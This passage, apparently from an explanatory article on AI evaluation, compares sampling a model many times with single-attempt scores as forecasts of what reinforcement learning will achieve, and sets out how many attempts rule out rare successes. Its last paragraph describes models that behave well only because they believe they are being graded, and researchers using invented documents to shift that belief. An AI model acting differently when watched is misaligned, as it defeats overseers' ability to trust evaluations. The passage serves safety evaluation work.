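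The base model's score at 256 attempts gave a clearer warning that many correct solutions were within reach. But it was too high as a forecast, since first-attempt accuracy stayed far below that level even after 450 steps. Repeated sampling can also underestimate what training will achieve. The Gemma model in Qu's experiment solved no held-out problems before RLVR and nearly half of them after it. A score over many attempts is therefore a better guide than a score on one, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the results of training.

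Evaluators should make more attempts when the risk is higher. Ruling out a success probability above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row, and someone who can check answers automatically could make far more attempts. The setup also matters, because the harness used by Oh and colleagues and the first steps supplied by Zhou and Li both led to solutions that plain sampling missed. For the most serious capabilities, evaluators can train a copy of the model on similar tasks and measure the result directly, although a negative result applies only to the training they tried.

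The same arithmetic applies to harmful behaviour. A model that gives 300 harmless responses could still behave harmfully 1% of the time, and further RL could make that behaviour dominant if the reward favours it. More sampling won't help if the model behaves well because it believes it is being graded, since every sample then shares the same bias. Evaluators would have to change that belief, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents, and repeat the test at several points during training. One of those researchers doubts that such documents will keep working on more capable models, which may be better at recognising false information.
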